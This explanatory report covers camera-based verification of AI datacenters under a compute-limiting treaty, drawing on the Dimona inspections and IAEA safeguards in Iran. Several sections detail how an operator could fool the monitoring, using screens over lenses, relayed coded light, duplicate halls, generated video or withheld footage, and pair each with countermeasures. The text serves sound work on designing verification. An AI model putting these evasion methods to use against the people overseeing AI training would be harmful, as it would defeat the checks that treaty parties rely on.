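In the 1960s, American scientists repeatedly visited the Dimona nuclear complex in Israel's Negev desert to check that it was not part of a weapons programme. Israel acknowledged the reactor there, but the Americans also wanted to know whether the site had a reprocessing plant, which chemically extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It had one underground, six storeys deep, but none of the visiting teams found it. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) counts nine visits between 1961 and 1969, while *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) counts eight.

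The visitors made several sensible checks. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) describes how a three-man team compared records of 40.96 tonnes of uranium with what was on the site, partly by counting pieces. The team chose buildings at random and looked for undeclared stocks. It counted 178 pieces of used fuel in the storage pond, where a glow called Cerenkov radiation confirmed that the fuel was radioactive. The team considered deliberate deception possible but unlikely. A year later, the *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) stated that no reprocessing plant existed or was under construction. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel had been producing weapons-grade plutonium since 1966 and secretly assembled its first nuclear devices a few weeks after the 1967 visit.

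Israeli staff spent weeks preparing the site before each team arrived. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1991 that they had also built a false control room. The history website Bunk quotes his description of its false panels and computer-driven instruments, and mentions fake walls around the lifts to the underground plant. Hersh relied on anonymous Israeli sources for the control room. The evidence for the plant is stronger, because the whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu revealed it in 1986 and Francis Perrin, who had led France's atomic energy programme, confirmed it.

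Cameras recording continuously would have made this deception much harder. Eight visits of about ten hours each, over eight years, covered roughly 0.1 per cent of the time. With continuous recording, the staff would have had to keep up the false scene permanently, and the cameras might have recorded them preparing it.

A camera above the reactor and its pond would have been especially useful, because it would probably have recorded far more fuel movements than Israel declared, unless the fuel left by a route outside its view. The 1966 team could not trace 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium that Israel had bought from Argentina, and warned that Israel could run it through the reactor between visits without detection. Up to then, Israel had declared removing 36 fuel elements from a core of 167, but Cohen and Burr write that it reprocessed the core every six months.

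A camera in the control room would have signed authentic pictures of false dials, and one in the building above the plant would have shown a wall. Someone who counted people carefully might have noticed staff disappearing behind that wall, but Israel could have given the plant another entrance. Inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the plant during construction. Cohen and Burr report that in September 1963 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol told senior ministers he feared the visiting Americans would discover the unfinished plant.

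Israel would also have had to permit the cameras. *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* (1965), a State Department memorandum, records that Israeli officials did not allow enough time for a thorough inspection and ruled questions about uranium purchases outside the scope of the visit. In 1967, the team asked to take smears, which are wipes that can pick up traces of radioactive material. The Israelis refused because the original agreement excluded instruments, photographs and sampling. A datacenter operator that can veto camera positions may not need to stage a false scene, because it can refuse the positions that would show what it wants to hide.

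The best warning came from Israeli sources, who told the American embassy in February 1967 that Israel had completed a reprocessing plant at Dimona or was about to. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes the resulting intelligence analysis as the first known document to treat systematic deception at Dimona as a factual claim. The scientists who visited two months later still found nothing.

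### Detecting a screen

Cameras and lights in a datacenter can do little to expose a staged room like the one at Dimona, but they can make other kinds of staging harder. A screen placed in front of the camera is the easiest to test for, because filming a screen leaves artifacts in the picture.

Software can look for signs that a camera is filming a screen. The screen and the image sensor are both grids of pixels, and two grids that almost match produce stripes called moiré. If the screen's pixels fall 1.05 camera pixels apart on the sensor, the grids go in and out of step every 21 camera pixels, which leaves faint stripes at that spacing. The screen may also flicker as it refreshes, and it can't easily show a bright status light and a dark gap between two servers with their true difference in brightness.

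A careful operator can remove many of the traces that reveal a filmed screen. A slight blur hides the pixel grid, and synchronising the screen with the camera reduces flicker. The camera's compression may erase some of the remaining traces. An operator with the detection software can also adjust the screen until the software no longer flags it. Checking for filmed screens should therefore catch a hasty forgery, but it should not be expected to stop a state.

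Depth is harder to fake. Two lenses side by side see a nearby object in slightly different positions:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between lenses ÷ distance to object

If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and two lenses 10 centimetres apart, a rack two metres away shifts by 100 pixels between the two images, and a rack ten metres away shifts by 20. If the camera were filming a single flat screen showing the racks, both would shift by the same amount. The operator could respond by putting a separate screen in front of each lens, each showing a correctly shifted picture.

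A depth sensor that times pulses of light can detect a screen placed in front of the camera. A pulse takes about 67 nanoseconds to travel to a wall ten metres away and back, but only 2 nanoseconds for a screen 30 centimetres away. To fake the depth readings, the operator would have to catch each pulse and return it with the right delay for every direction.

Cameras with overlapping views, arranged to reveal tampering, would also film someone putting a screen in front of one of them. The operator would have to cover the cameras almost simultaneously, perhaps during a staged power cut. The screens would then have to show consistent scenes, so that a technician who left one camera's view appeared in the next at the right moment. The operator could generate these scenes from a computer model of the hall, but every camera adds work and another chance of a mistake.

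None of these checks exposes a duplicate hall or decoy servers, which have real depth and look consistent from every side.

### Hiding a code in the room's light

A verifier can also make the lighting unpredictable. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to vary the brightness of lamps so slightly that the changes resemble ordinary camera noise. Researchers at Cornell University designed the method for speeches and interviews, where the organiser controls the lights but not the audience's cameras.

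For one pixel and one lamp, the recorded brightness is

*y(t)* = (*l* + *c(t)*) × *r* + *n(t)*

where *l* is the lamp's normal power, *c(t)* the secret code added to it, *r* the share of the lamp's light that reaches the pixel, and *n(t)* noise. The code averages zero. Someone who knows it can multiply each frame's brightness by the code and average the results. The steady part cancels out, and what remains is proportional to *r*.

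Take a lamp with power 100 and a toy code of +2, −2, +2, −2. A pixel on a real rack with *r* = 0.5 records 51, 49, 51, 49. Multiplying by the code and averaging gives

(102 − 98 + 102 − 98) ÷ 4 = 2

Dividing by 4, the average square of the code, gives the correct value of 0.5. If a forger later pastes in an object with a constant brightness of 50, the same calculation gives 0 for that object. Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a picture of the scene as that lamp alone would light it, in which the pasted object appears black.

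Michael and colleagues tested this on video of a lecture hall, in which they changed a slide, added a nonexistent surveillance camera to the back wall and cut out a spoken word. The added content did not seem to reflect the coded light, and the missing word left a break in the code's timing. In a staged interview, the code showed that misleading answers came from footage recorded before the questions. They also tried some basic attacks by forgers who knew about the method. Such a forger has to fake a second picture for each lamp as well as the visible video, without knowing the code.

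*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025) describes VeriLight, a related system from Columbia University and MIT that puts signatures into the light at a live speech. Every genuine recording of the speech then contains them.

Unlike these forgers, a datacenter operator can be in the room with the lamps. It can put a light sensor beside each one and read the code in real time instead of recovering it from a noisy video. The code still detects edits to old footage, but its security against a screen in front of the lens depends on how fast the operator can copy the light.

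### Why 20 random patterns may not be enough

Suppose the verifier controls three lamps in the hall and can switch each on or off, which gives eight patterns. It sends 20 random patterns and checks that the picture changes to match. An operator that had to guess every pattern in advance would succeed with probability

8⁻²⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰ ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹

or less than once in a billion billion attempts.

But the operator can see which lamps are on, so it doesn't have to guess. It also needs very little preparation, because the light from the lamps adds together. Suppose a pixel's raw brightness is 5 with all lamps off, and the lamps add 40, 25 and 10. With the first and third lamps on, the brightness is 5 + 40 + 10 = 55. The operator can photograph the empty hall four times, once in the dark and once with each lamp, and use those pictures to calculate how the hall would look under every pattern.

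It then has to show the result quickly enough. Assume that the sensor reads the lamps in 0.01 milliseconds, a computer combines the pictures in 2 milliseconds, and a screen that refreshes 240 times a second shows the result within another 4.2. The total is about 6 milliseconds, while the camera records a frame only every 33. If this equipment handles 99 challenges out of 100 correctly, it passes all 20 with probability

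0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The verifier could repeat the test every day. With 1,840 challenges over 92 days, a 1 per cent failure rate would almost certainly produce several failures. But an honest operator's equipment sometimes fails too, and a well-rehearsed operator may pass more than 99 per cent of the challenges.

The test is much stronger if the lamps flicker faster. Many image sensors read a picture row by row, so a lamp that flickers within a frame produces stripes. A sensor that reads 2,160 rows in 16 milliseconds, for example, takes 7.4 microseconds per row. An ordinary screen can't redraw fast enough to copy the stripes. The camera should time the lamps directly, because network delays can vary by several milliseconds and hide a slow forgery.

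An operator could still control the screen's backlight from a sensor on the lamp. If several lamps flickered independently, the screen would need a separate, equally fast layer for each one. A duplicate hall would be easier to use. An optical fibre can carry the lamp signals to a hall one kilometre away in about 5 microseconds, less time than the camera takes to read one row. Identical lamps in identical positions would then produce nearly the right stripes, apart from differences in dust, reflections and the exact angle of each door.

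### Moving an object on request

The four stored photographs stop working when something moves, because a person or object casts shadows and blocks reflections. The verifier can exploit this by asking for an unpredictable movement. At a random time, it might ask a technician to place one of 12 objects left by the inspectors in front of a particular rack, turned to one of eight angles. With 200 racks, there are

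200 × 12 × 8 = 19,200

possible requests. An operator could hardly film all of them in advance for every camera, especially with different technicians and lamps.

The deadline is a weak point because a technician may need two minutes to reach the rack, which also gives the operator two minutes to create a false video. Combining the movement with fast coded light makes this harder, since the operator must then calculate within microseconds how the changing light falls on a moving person.

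Recent AI models have greatly reduced the work of making such a video. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates a scene in 720p at 24 frames a second while a user moves through it, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. A datacenter feed has a higher resolution and runs for months. But the racks hardly change, so the operator could use real pictures of the hall and generate only the technician, the object and their shadows.

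Before models like this, a forger might have needed a team of animators for every unusual request. A verifier installing cameras in 2026 should assume that the operator will soon be able to produce a convincing picture of almost any simple action before the deadline. Michael and colleagues similarly argue that, for video in general, detection based only on whether footage looks natural will fail in the long term. Tests based on timing should remain useful for longer, because an extra processing step always adds some delay, though faster hardware can shrink it.

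Requests to move an object also can't expose a duplicate hall, because another technician can carry them out there with copies of the 12 objects. To prevent this, the verifier needs an object that the operator can't copy.

### Objects that answer questions

*Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) proposed "virtual proofs", which let one party prove a physical fact to another over a digital connection without a secret key or tamper-resistant sensor at the site. The verifier prepares a "witness object", measures how it responds to many random challenges, and keeps the results secret. The operator then receives the object and later has to answer some of the same challenges, each of which the verifier uses only once.

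The witness object is a physically unclonable function, like the ones that can replace a stored key in a camera, but its responses also depend on the fact in question. To prove a temperature, Rührmair and colleagues used a circuit whose answers changed with temperature. They applied a million challenges at temperatures from 27 to 75 degrees Celsius, in steps of four degrees. At least 3.1 per cent of the answers differed between any two temperatures, while at most 1.4 per cent were unstable at a constant temperature. With 10,000 challenges, the verifier could therefore expect at most about 140 wrong answers if the circuit was at the claimed temperature, and at least 310 if it was at any other tested temperature.

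They also proved the distance between two blocks of silicone filled with glass beads. A laser shone through both blocks produces a complicated pattern of bright and dark spots that depends on their positions. The patterns differed by 8.7 per cent on average when they removed the blocks and put them back in the same place, and by 36.3 per cent when they changed the distance. Inspectors could attach one block to a rack and the other to the wall behind it, so that moving the rack would change the pattern. The tests covered only small distances under precise laboratory conditions, and the method would be much harder to use in a vibrating hall.

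These proofs cover only the witness object, not its surroundings. An operator could warm a temperature-sensitive circuit on an idle server with a small heater. The operator could also unscrew the blocks and move them, along with a piece of the rack and the wall, to a duplicate hall. A witness object is more useful if removing it destroys it, or if the room itself is the object.

### The radio fingerprint of a room

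Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) used a whole room as a witness object in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*. A radio signal reflects off the room's walls and contents before reaching a receiver, so the received signal's strength at different frequencies forms a fingerprint of the room. They intended the method mainly for stored nuclear warheads but mention datacenters as another possible use.

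The test room was a steel container six metres long with empty steel drums inside. It also held 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on a motor with 200 positions. A challenge sets the angles of all 20 mirrors, and the response is the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. One measurement takes about 0.4 seconds.

Inspectors visit once to install the equipment, and the room is then sealed. They measure the responses to a random list of challenges that the operator must not learn. After they leave, the verifier sends challenges from the list and expects the correct responses within a short time. It can mix in random challenges whose responses it doesn't know, because the operator can't tell which ones they are. Challenges should come only about a minute apart, so that the operator has little time to tamper.

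One challenge an hour for 92 days requires a list of 2,208 entries, which the inspectors can measure in about 15 minutes. One challenge a minute requires 132,480 entries, which take almost 15 hours. The inspectors must keep the list secret, because an operator who learned it by filming the mirrors with a hidden camera during set-up could measure all the answers, then empty the room and play them back.

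Moving a drum by about one millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation over four weeks. Moving it about 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. The room is also very hard to copy. Inspectors can add crumpled foil or irregular metal foam, and Tobisch and colleagues calculate that a full simulation would involve about a trillion unknowns, around a thousand times as many as the largest current simulations.

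An operator could instead train a neural network to predict the responses. With 20 mirrors, each with at least eight clearly different positions, there are at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, challenges. This is the same number as in the lamp example, and it again overstates the security. Networks trained on up to 1.28 million measurements could not fool the verifier when it used 16 or more mirrors. Extrapolating from these results gives an estimate of about 3 million measurements to break a system with 16 mirrors and 11 million to break one with 20. Collecting 11 million takes about eight weeks.

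If inspectors returned only every 13 weeks, the operator would therefore have enough time to break the 20-mirror system. The operator would have to make these measurements before changing the room, so the system could still protect the room for the first few weeks. Adding mirrors makes the system harder to learn, and slower equipment would reduce the number of measurements the operator can make. The radio method is still far stronger than three lamps, which the operator can break with four photographs.

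The method also has an important advantage over a signed camera: it doesn't rely on a device key, so the operator can't predict the room's responses by stealing a key or opening the measuring equipment. But it is poorly suited to a working datacenter, where people walk through the aisles, fans spin and staff replace about one accelerator a week. If a movement of one millimetre matters, a single repair could make the whole list of responses useless.

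It seems better suited to things that should stay still. The verifier could use it for a locked store of unplugged chips, while signed cameras watch the working hall. It could also protect a small enclosure. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) uses antennas inside a computer's case to detect whether someone has opened it, inserted a probe, moved a cable or added a chip. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves. A cabinet with a power meter or network tap would be a good place to try this approach.

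### Tying a camera to its place

A duplicate hall can pass most visual tests, so the verifier needs evidence that the camera is still where the inspectors put it. Satellite navigation doesn't help much, because its signals are weak indoors and an operator can imitate them.

A camera's reply time limits how far away it can be. If a trusted computer sends it a random number and receives a signed reply 0.5 milliseconds later, the camera can't be more than 75 kilometres away, because light travels only 150 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Relaying the messages to a distant camera adds delay, so the operator could make that camera seem close only by putting a stolen device key in a nearby computer.

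Seventy-five kilometres is too coarse to distinguish two halls on the same site. Light travels 100 metres and back in 0.67 microseconds, and computing a signature takes far longer. The inspectors could install radio devices in the walls that measure the delay to the camera without waiting for a signature. Rührmair and colleagues suggest that circuits working at gigahertz speeds could in principle show that two objects are within 30 centimetres or a few metres of each other, since light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, but they did not build this version. The operator must also be unable to move the wall devices together with the camera, so it would be best to embed them in the concrete.

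A cheaper method is to have the camera detect when someone moves it. A motion sensor inside the sealed housing can add its readings to the signed data, and the camera can erase its key if someone lifts it off its mount. Building vibrations may cause false alarms, so the alarm threshold has to be well above their normal level. A battery must keep the sensor running during power cuts, or the operator could switch off the power and carry the camera away.

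Cameras can also link the hall to a known site if their views overlap all the way from the racks to an outdoor gate. The verifier can then compare the weather and passing vehicles at the gate with satellite pictures. This works only if every camera along the route is genuine and nobody has moved it.

The simplest test is for an inspector to arrive unannounced, stand in front of a camera and hold up a number that a colleague at home has just chosen. If the colleague sees a different scene on the signed feed, the camera has a screen in front of it or is somewhere else. The inspector should also touch the rack and look closely at the lens, because an operator with a fast video generator could insert the inspector's image into a false video. An operator with an hour's warning could remove a few screens but would struggle to bring back 200 racks it had moved elsewhere.

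All the remote tests compare the hall with a record from an earlier visit, so that record has to be correct. If the inspectors install the cameras in a hall full of decoys, the feed will match the record for years without revealing that they are decoys. Before signing begins, the inspectors need to open a random sample of servers, query the chips for their identities, and trace the power and network cables to the walls. They should also photograph small features that are hard to copy, such as scratches and stains in the concrete.

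Inspectors also need to search beyond the hall. Measuring the building inside and out can reveal space missing from the floor plan, and construction records or ground-penetrating radar may help find rooms below it. Americans visited Dimona while the reprocessing plant was still under construction, but they could not insist on such a search. In 1964, a team spent 11 hours there on a visit that Cohen and Burr describe as important for setting a baseline. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that the team believed it had inspected every significant facility on the site.

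## What have nuclear inspectors learned from cameras that sign their images?

The American teams that visited Dimona saw the site for about ten hours a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation in the UN system that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, also can't keep inspectors at all of its more than a thousand sites continuously. It uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits, and for more than a decade it has used cameras that protect their pictures cryptographically.

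Inspectors use seals and cameras to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge. Suppose an inspector measures the used fuel in 40 steel casks in March and seals the lids. If the seals are intact in June and the pictures show that nobody moved a cask, the March measurements still hold and don't need to be repeated. Georgia Tech describes continuity of knowledge as a chain of verification over time, which is lost once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras.

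### Seals and cameras together

The IAEA's most common seal is a simple metal cap. Fournier explains in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (2016) that the IAEA records unique markings inside each cap before issuing it. Inspectors later take the used cap back to headquarters and compare its markings with the record, so an intruder can't fit a new cap without being noticed.

An electronic seal sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre and records the exact time when anyone opens or closes the loop. Inspectors can connect the seal to a camera so that opening the loop triggers a picture showing who was there.

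In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras. It was responsible for 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, and monitored 165 facilities remotely. Its figures show a similar number of cameras in 2021 (1,378) and 2022 (1,414). A single datacenter hall with 200 cameras would have about a seventh as many as the IAEA maintains worldwide.

Even in nuclear inspection, cameras are a supporting measure. Richter (2021) explains in *Containment and Surveillance* that seals and cameras can only indicate a possible diversion, and that they complement nuclear accountancy, in which people count and measure the material itself. However, seals and cameras are becoming more important in highly automated plants.

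### The camera and its record

The IAEA still calls its current equipment the Next Generation Surveillance System. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) dates the technology to around 2007 and its first field use to 2010. The current cameras use components called DCM-C5 and DCM-A1.

The camera keeps its image sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic keys in a protected core that detects intrusion. The camera can therefore authenticate each picture before it leaves the core, which makes it much harder to inject false images. Liu and colleagues later proposed a similar arrangement for ProvCam.

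A tamper-indicating housing surrounds the camera's core, and a battery can run the camera for long periods without outside power. Fournier mentions three layers of cryptographic protection, which keep the data authentic and confidential. In larger installations, a separate unit collects each camera's pictures and keeps one copy on a memory card and another on shared storage.

These cameras take still pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more. Stills save battery power and are easier to review than film. In a fuel store, inspectors can use a long interval because moving the material takes a crane. If an event is in view for less than one interval, the chance of catching it is

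time in view ÷ interval between pictures

The durations in this table are assumptions, but they show why the same setting would not suit a datacenter.

| Interval | Pictures a day | Person carrying a chip, 30 seconds | Server swap, 10 minutes | Cask moved by crane, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 50% | Certain | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 5% | One picture | 12 pictures |

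An operator who can tell when the camera takes a picture can beat these odds by acting in between.

Software picks out the pictures with movement, and inspectors check whether those pictures fit the operations the plant reported. Inspectors often compare the pictures with radiation detector readings, since a picture can show what caused a sudden change in the readings. In *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues describe a replacement for review software that inspectorates had used for more than two decades.

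Reviewing the images takes inspectors a lot of time, even though there are only about 1,400 cameras and they mostly film slow events. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency has authorised a neural network for image review at seven facilities in Canada, and that this has saved substantial time. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) still expect the growing volume of surveillance data to strain the IAEA's resources.

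The equipment itself seems very reliable. For the year to June 2025, the IAEA puts the availability of its digital surveillance, unattended monitors, radiation-measuring systems and electronic seals above 99.9 per cent, which it defines as

1 − (system failures ÷ total number of system uses)

Fewer than one use in a thousand therefore failed. But the figure combines several kinds of equipment, so it isn't a failure rate for cameras alone. It also doesn't measure lost time, since an hour-long failure counts the same as a month-long one, and it presumably doesn't count cameras that the host state has taken down as failures.

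The IAEA credits this reliability to redundant equipment and preventive maintenance. Neutron radiation disrupted the electronics of an earlier generation of its digital cameras, a weakness nobody had found before installation. Datacenters have much less radiation, but a new camera would still need a long trial in a hot, vibrating aisle before anyone could treat a gap in its feed as suspicious.

Replacing the cameras takes years. Finker and colleagues expected the IAEA to need a new generation from 2025, but by the middle of that year it had not quite finished switching to the current one. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists new camera capabilities among 17 top priorities for which the agency needs outside support. The agency also wants to detect breaches in unattended systems faster. A datacenter treaty would need a budget for the second generation of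 cameras as well as the first.

### Ukraine and Iran

During the war in Ukraine, remote monitoring helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors struggled to reach. The Ukrainian government wanted the monitoring to continue. In Iran, the cameras could also record, but the government withheld the pictures.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. The extra measures included cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra measures. The cameras continued to record under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would release them only if the sanctions ended.

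In June 2021, an attack that Iran called sabotage hit a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras and later showed them to inspectors. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing. On 13 September, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told reporters that inspectors would repair the cameras in Iran "in the coming days" (Iran International, *Agency inspectors will repair surveillance cameras in Iran in the coming days*, 2021). Restoring the cameras at Karaj took another agreement, in December. The Jerusalem Post quoted the IAEA's statement that new cameras would replace those Iran had removed.

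In June 2022, as the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras but left in place more than 40 covered by the basic safeguards agreement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* describes a later deal under which the IAEA began to reinstall some cameras, but does not give their number or locations.

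The new cameras could not show what had happened in their absence. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and some of their parts, and could not restore it. In September 2025, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) still cited the IAEA's finding that Iran did not allow monitoring under the 2015 deal.

By then the gap had become much wider. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Shortly before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium at over 400 kilograms. All inspections stopped. Iran suspended cooperation in early July, and the inspectors had to leave the country, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* recounts.

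On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but the IAEA (2025) did not publish them. By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA (2025) asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated design information on the damaged sites. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its Board that Iran was still giving access to undamaged facilities but was otherwise not providing the reports or access that its safeguards agreement requires. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, is part of the series of reports the Board requested in November 2025.

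### When the host keeps the recordings

Even perfect signatures on the recordings from 2021 would not have helped the IAEA while Iran held them, because inspectors could have authenticated the images only after Iran released them.

A datacenter has the same weakness if the operator stores the video and sends the verifier only hashes. The hashes prevent the operator from substituting another recording, but it can still refuse to hand over the real one or report that a fire destroyed the disks.

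This possibility limits how well a signed feed deters cheating. If being caught on video costs the operator *C*, but refusing to release the video costs only *R*, a guilty operator will choose whichever is cheaper. The earlier condition for staying honest becomes

*p* × min(*C*, *R*) > *G*

where *p* is now the chance that the verifier asks for the incriminating hour. With the earlier figures (a gain of 10, a cost of 100 and a 30 per cent chance), cheating doesn't pay. If refusal costs only 20, the expected loss falls to 6 and cheating pays, even though the camera recorded everything.

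The verifier can reduce the problem by receiving the video itself as the camera records it. The operator could still cut the connection but could no longer withhold video it had already sent. The drawback is that video leaves the building every day, even when it shows only innocent activity.

The treaty can also discourage operators from refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a presumed violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a breach in its own right. A deadline would help, because if the operator must deliver any requested hour of footage within three days, everyone can see whether it has complied without having to prove what the recording contains.

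The parties should agree on the penalty for removing cameras before the first dispute. In June 2022, monitoring decreased during a period of diplomatic pressure, and inspectors couldn't impose a penalty themselves. A state can remove cameras in protest with few consequences, but inspectors may never recover the evidence they lose.

### Counting again after a gap

Most gaps are much smaller than Iran's. If one camera fails overnight, inspectors can first look for other evidence from the same hours, such as a second camera's pictures, intact seals or radiation readings. Some sites have two separate systems for this reason, and the IAEA recently approved this setup for a used-fuel store in Brazil.

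If no other evidence covers those hours, inspectors can count and measure again. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how a facility lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA uses the list in a material balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 150 should have 1,050. If inspectors measure 1,046, then 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. With a typical measurement error of 3 kilograms, that is no cause for alarm, but a shortfall of 20 kilograms would require an explanation.

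If the explanation is unsatisfactory or the state refuses access, the IAEA can demand a special report, then take the matter to its Board and finally to the UN Security Council. By 2026, both bodies were receiving reports on Iran, but inspectors still lacked the access they needed. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, and Georgia Tech notes that outsiders have since relied on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

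New measurements can fill some gaps better than others. Iran's enriched uranium still exists, so inspectors could weigh it if they reached it, though some may be under rubble. The missing history of centrifuge production is harder to reconstruct, because inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them but can't tell how many others its workshops made.

In this respect, AI chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium. After a gap in camera coverage at the hall with 200 racks, inspectors could check all 12,800 declared accelerators by serial number. They would learn whether any were missing, but not whether another thousand had passed through the hall on their way to a hidden site. To detect those, they would need records from the chip factory or its customers.

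### What is left to measure after a computation?

Computation uses electricity and produces heat, which soon disperses. It may also produce a trained model, but the operator can copy the model to a drive, take it away and erase the original, so inspectors who arrive a day later have no material to weigh.

The closest equivalent to weighing is to re-run samples of the declared work on physically secured chips, as in the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe. Suppose the cameras and power meters both fail for ten hours, and the operator declares 1,000 pieces of work for that period. If 5 per cent of the declarations are false and the verifier re-runs 60 random pieces, its chance of finding at least one false declaration is

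1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The re-run uses only 6 per cent of the original computing. But the operator must have kept the data, code and intermediate results, and a verifier should have received hashes of them before the gap. Otherwise the operator could fabricate convincing records afterwards. Small numerical differences between runs can also prevent an honest operator's re-run from matching the original. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to test for data and code designed to fool a partial re-run.

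Re-running declared work doesn't reveal undeclared work, so the verifier also needs the sensors' estimate of the hall's total computing. In ten hours, the hall could supply 128,000 accelerator-hours. If the declared work needed 115,000, the other 13,000 were either idle time or undeclared work. With the power readings missing, the verifier can't tell which.

It can at least calculate the worst case. Assume that each accelerator performs 4×10¹⁴ operations a second during training, and that the agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations. In ten hours, the whole hall could perform

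12,800 × 4×10¹⁴ × 36,000 ≈ 1.8×10²³ operations

or about 2 per cent of the limit. A forbidden run would need the entire hall for about 23 days, so one lost night matters little if the chips are all there in the morning. A dozen such nights could be a different matter, and the agreement could set a maximum for the total lost time in a year.

This estimate covers only the computing done during the gap. In ten hours, a technician could also fit a cable that bypasses a power meter. Even after a short gap, inspectors should therefore examine the meters, cables and seals before they trust the feeds again.

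Another advantage of re-measuring uranium is that the scale gives the right weight even if the plant's records are false, whereas re-running a computation starts with records that the operator chose to keep. Avoiding gaps in the camera footage is therefore more important in a datacenter than in a fuel store.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

The analogy with nuclear inspection works well for large objects that should stay where they are. A locked store of unplugged chips resembles a store of used fuel, and cameras at the exits of a datacenter hall serve the same purpose as cameras at the points nuclear material must pass through. The IAEA also estimates a research reactor's power from its cooling water and can investigate if the result exceeds the declared level. A verifier could estimate a hall's power in the same way.

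The analogy is much weaker for small parts and for the computing itself. Used fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive, so nobody can carry it out in a bag. Radiation detectors can track it where cameras can't see, and surface wipes can reveal traces of past nuclear work. A chip that is switched off emits no comparable signal, and a datacenter can go from one forbidden computation to another within seconds without anything in the hall moving.

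Confidentiality is also harder to protect in a datacenter than at a nuclear plant. An IAEA camera above a storage pond may take 144 pictures a day of water and fuel racks. At one picture a second, 200 datacenter cameras would take about 17 million a day, showing staff, customers' equipment and the layout of the network. Nuclear plants, especially enrichment plants, have secrets too, but the IAEA can often place its cameras where little is happening. A verifier watching repairs in a datacenter would need close views of the equipment that the operator most wants to hide.

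Nuclear inspectors also work under a treaty. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, which had established rights of access and a department of more than 800 people. Krawec compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. She rated the feasibility of a datacenter version of the nuclear inventory list as low for now, because it requires a central verification body that doesn't exist. She rated the feasibility of a public database of openly available information as high, since researchers could build it without any state's consent. Cameras inside a datacenter clearly need that consent.

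The IAEA's experience also comes mostly from states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA safeguards only at selected facilities. They include the United States and China, the two countries with which an agreement to limit AI training would probably have to begin.

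## How can both sides trust the same camera without exposing secrets?

The United States and China would each hesitate to accept a camera that the other had built or had held unsupervised. The verifier fears that the operator has altered the camera to sign false pictures. The operator fears that the camera hides a microphone or a radio, or that even genuine pictures will reveal too much. Reassuring one side tends to alarm the other. If inspectors take the camera away to examine it in private, the operator will worry that they tampered with it, and if the operator examines it last, the inspectors will have the same worry.

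### Authentication and certification

Arms-control engineers treat these fears as two separate problems. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines certification as the process by which the host of an inspection gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and won't reveal secrets outside the agreement's scope. Authentication is the process by which the inspecting side gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data. In a datacenter, the host is the operator and the inspecting side is the verifier.

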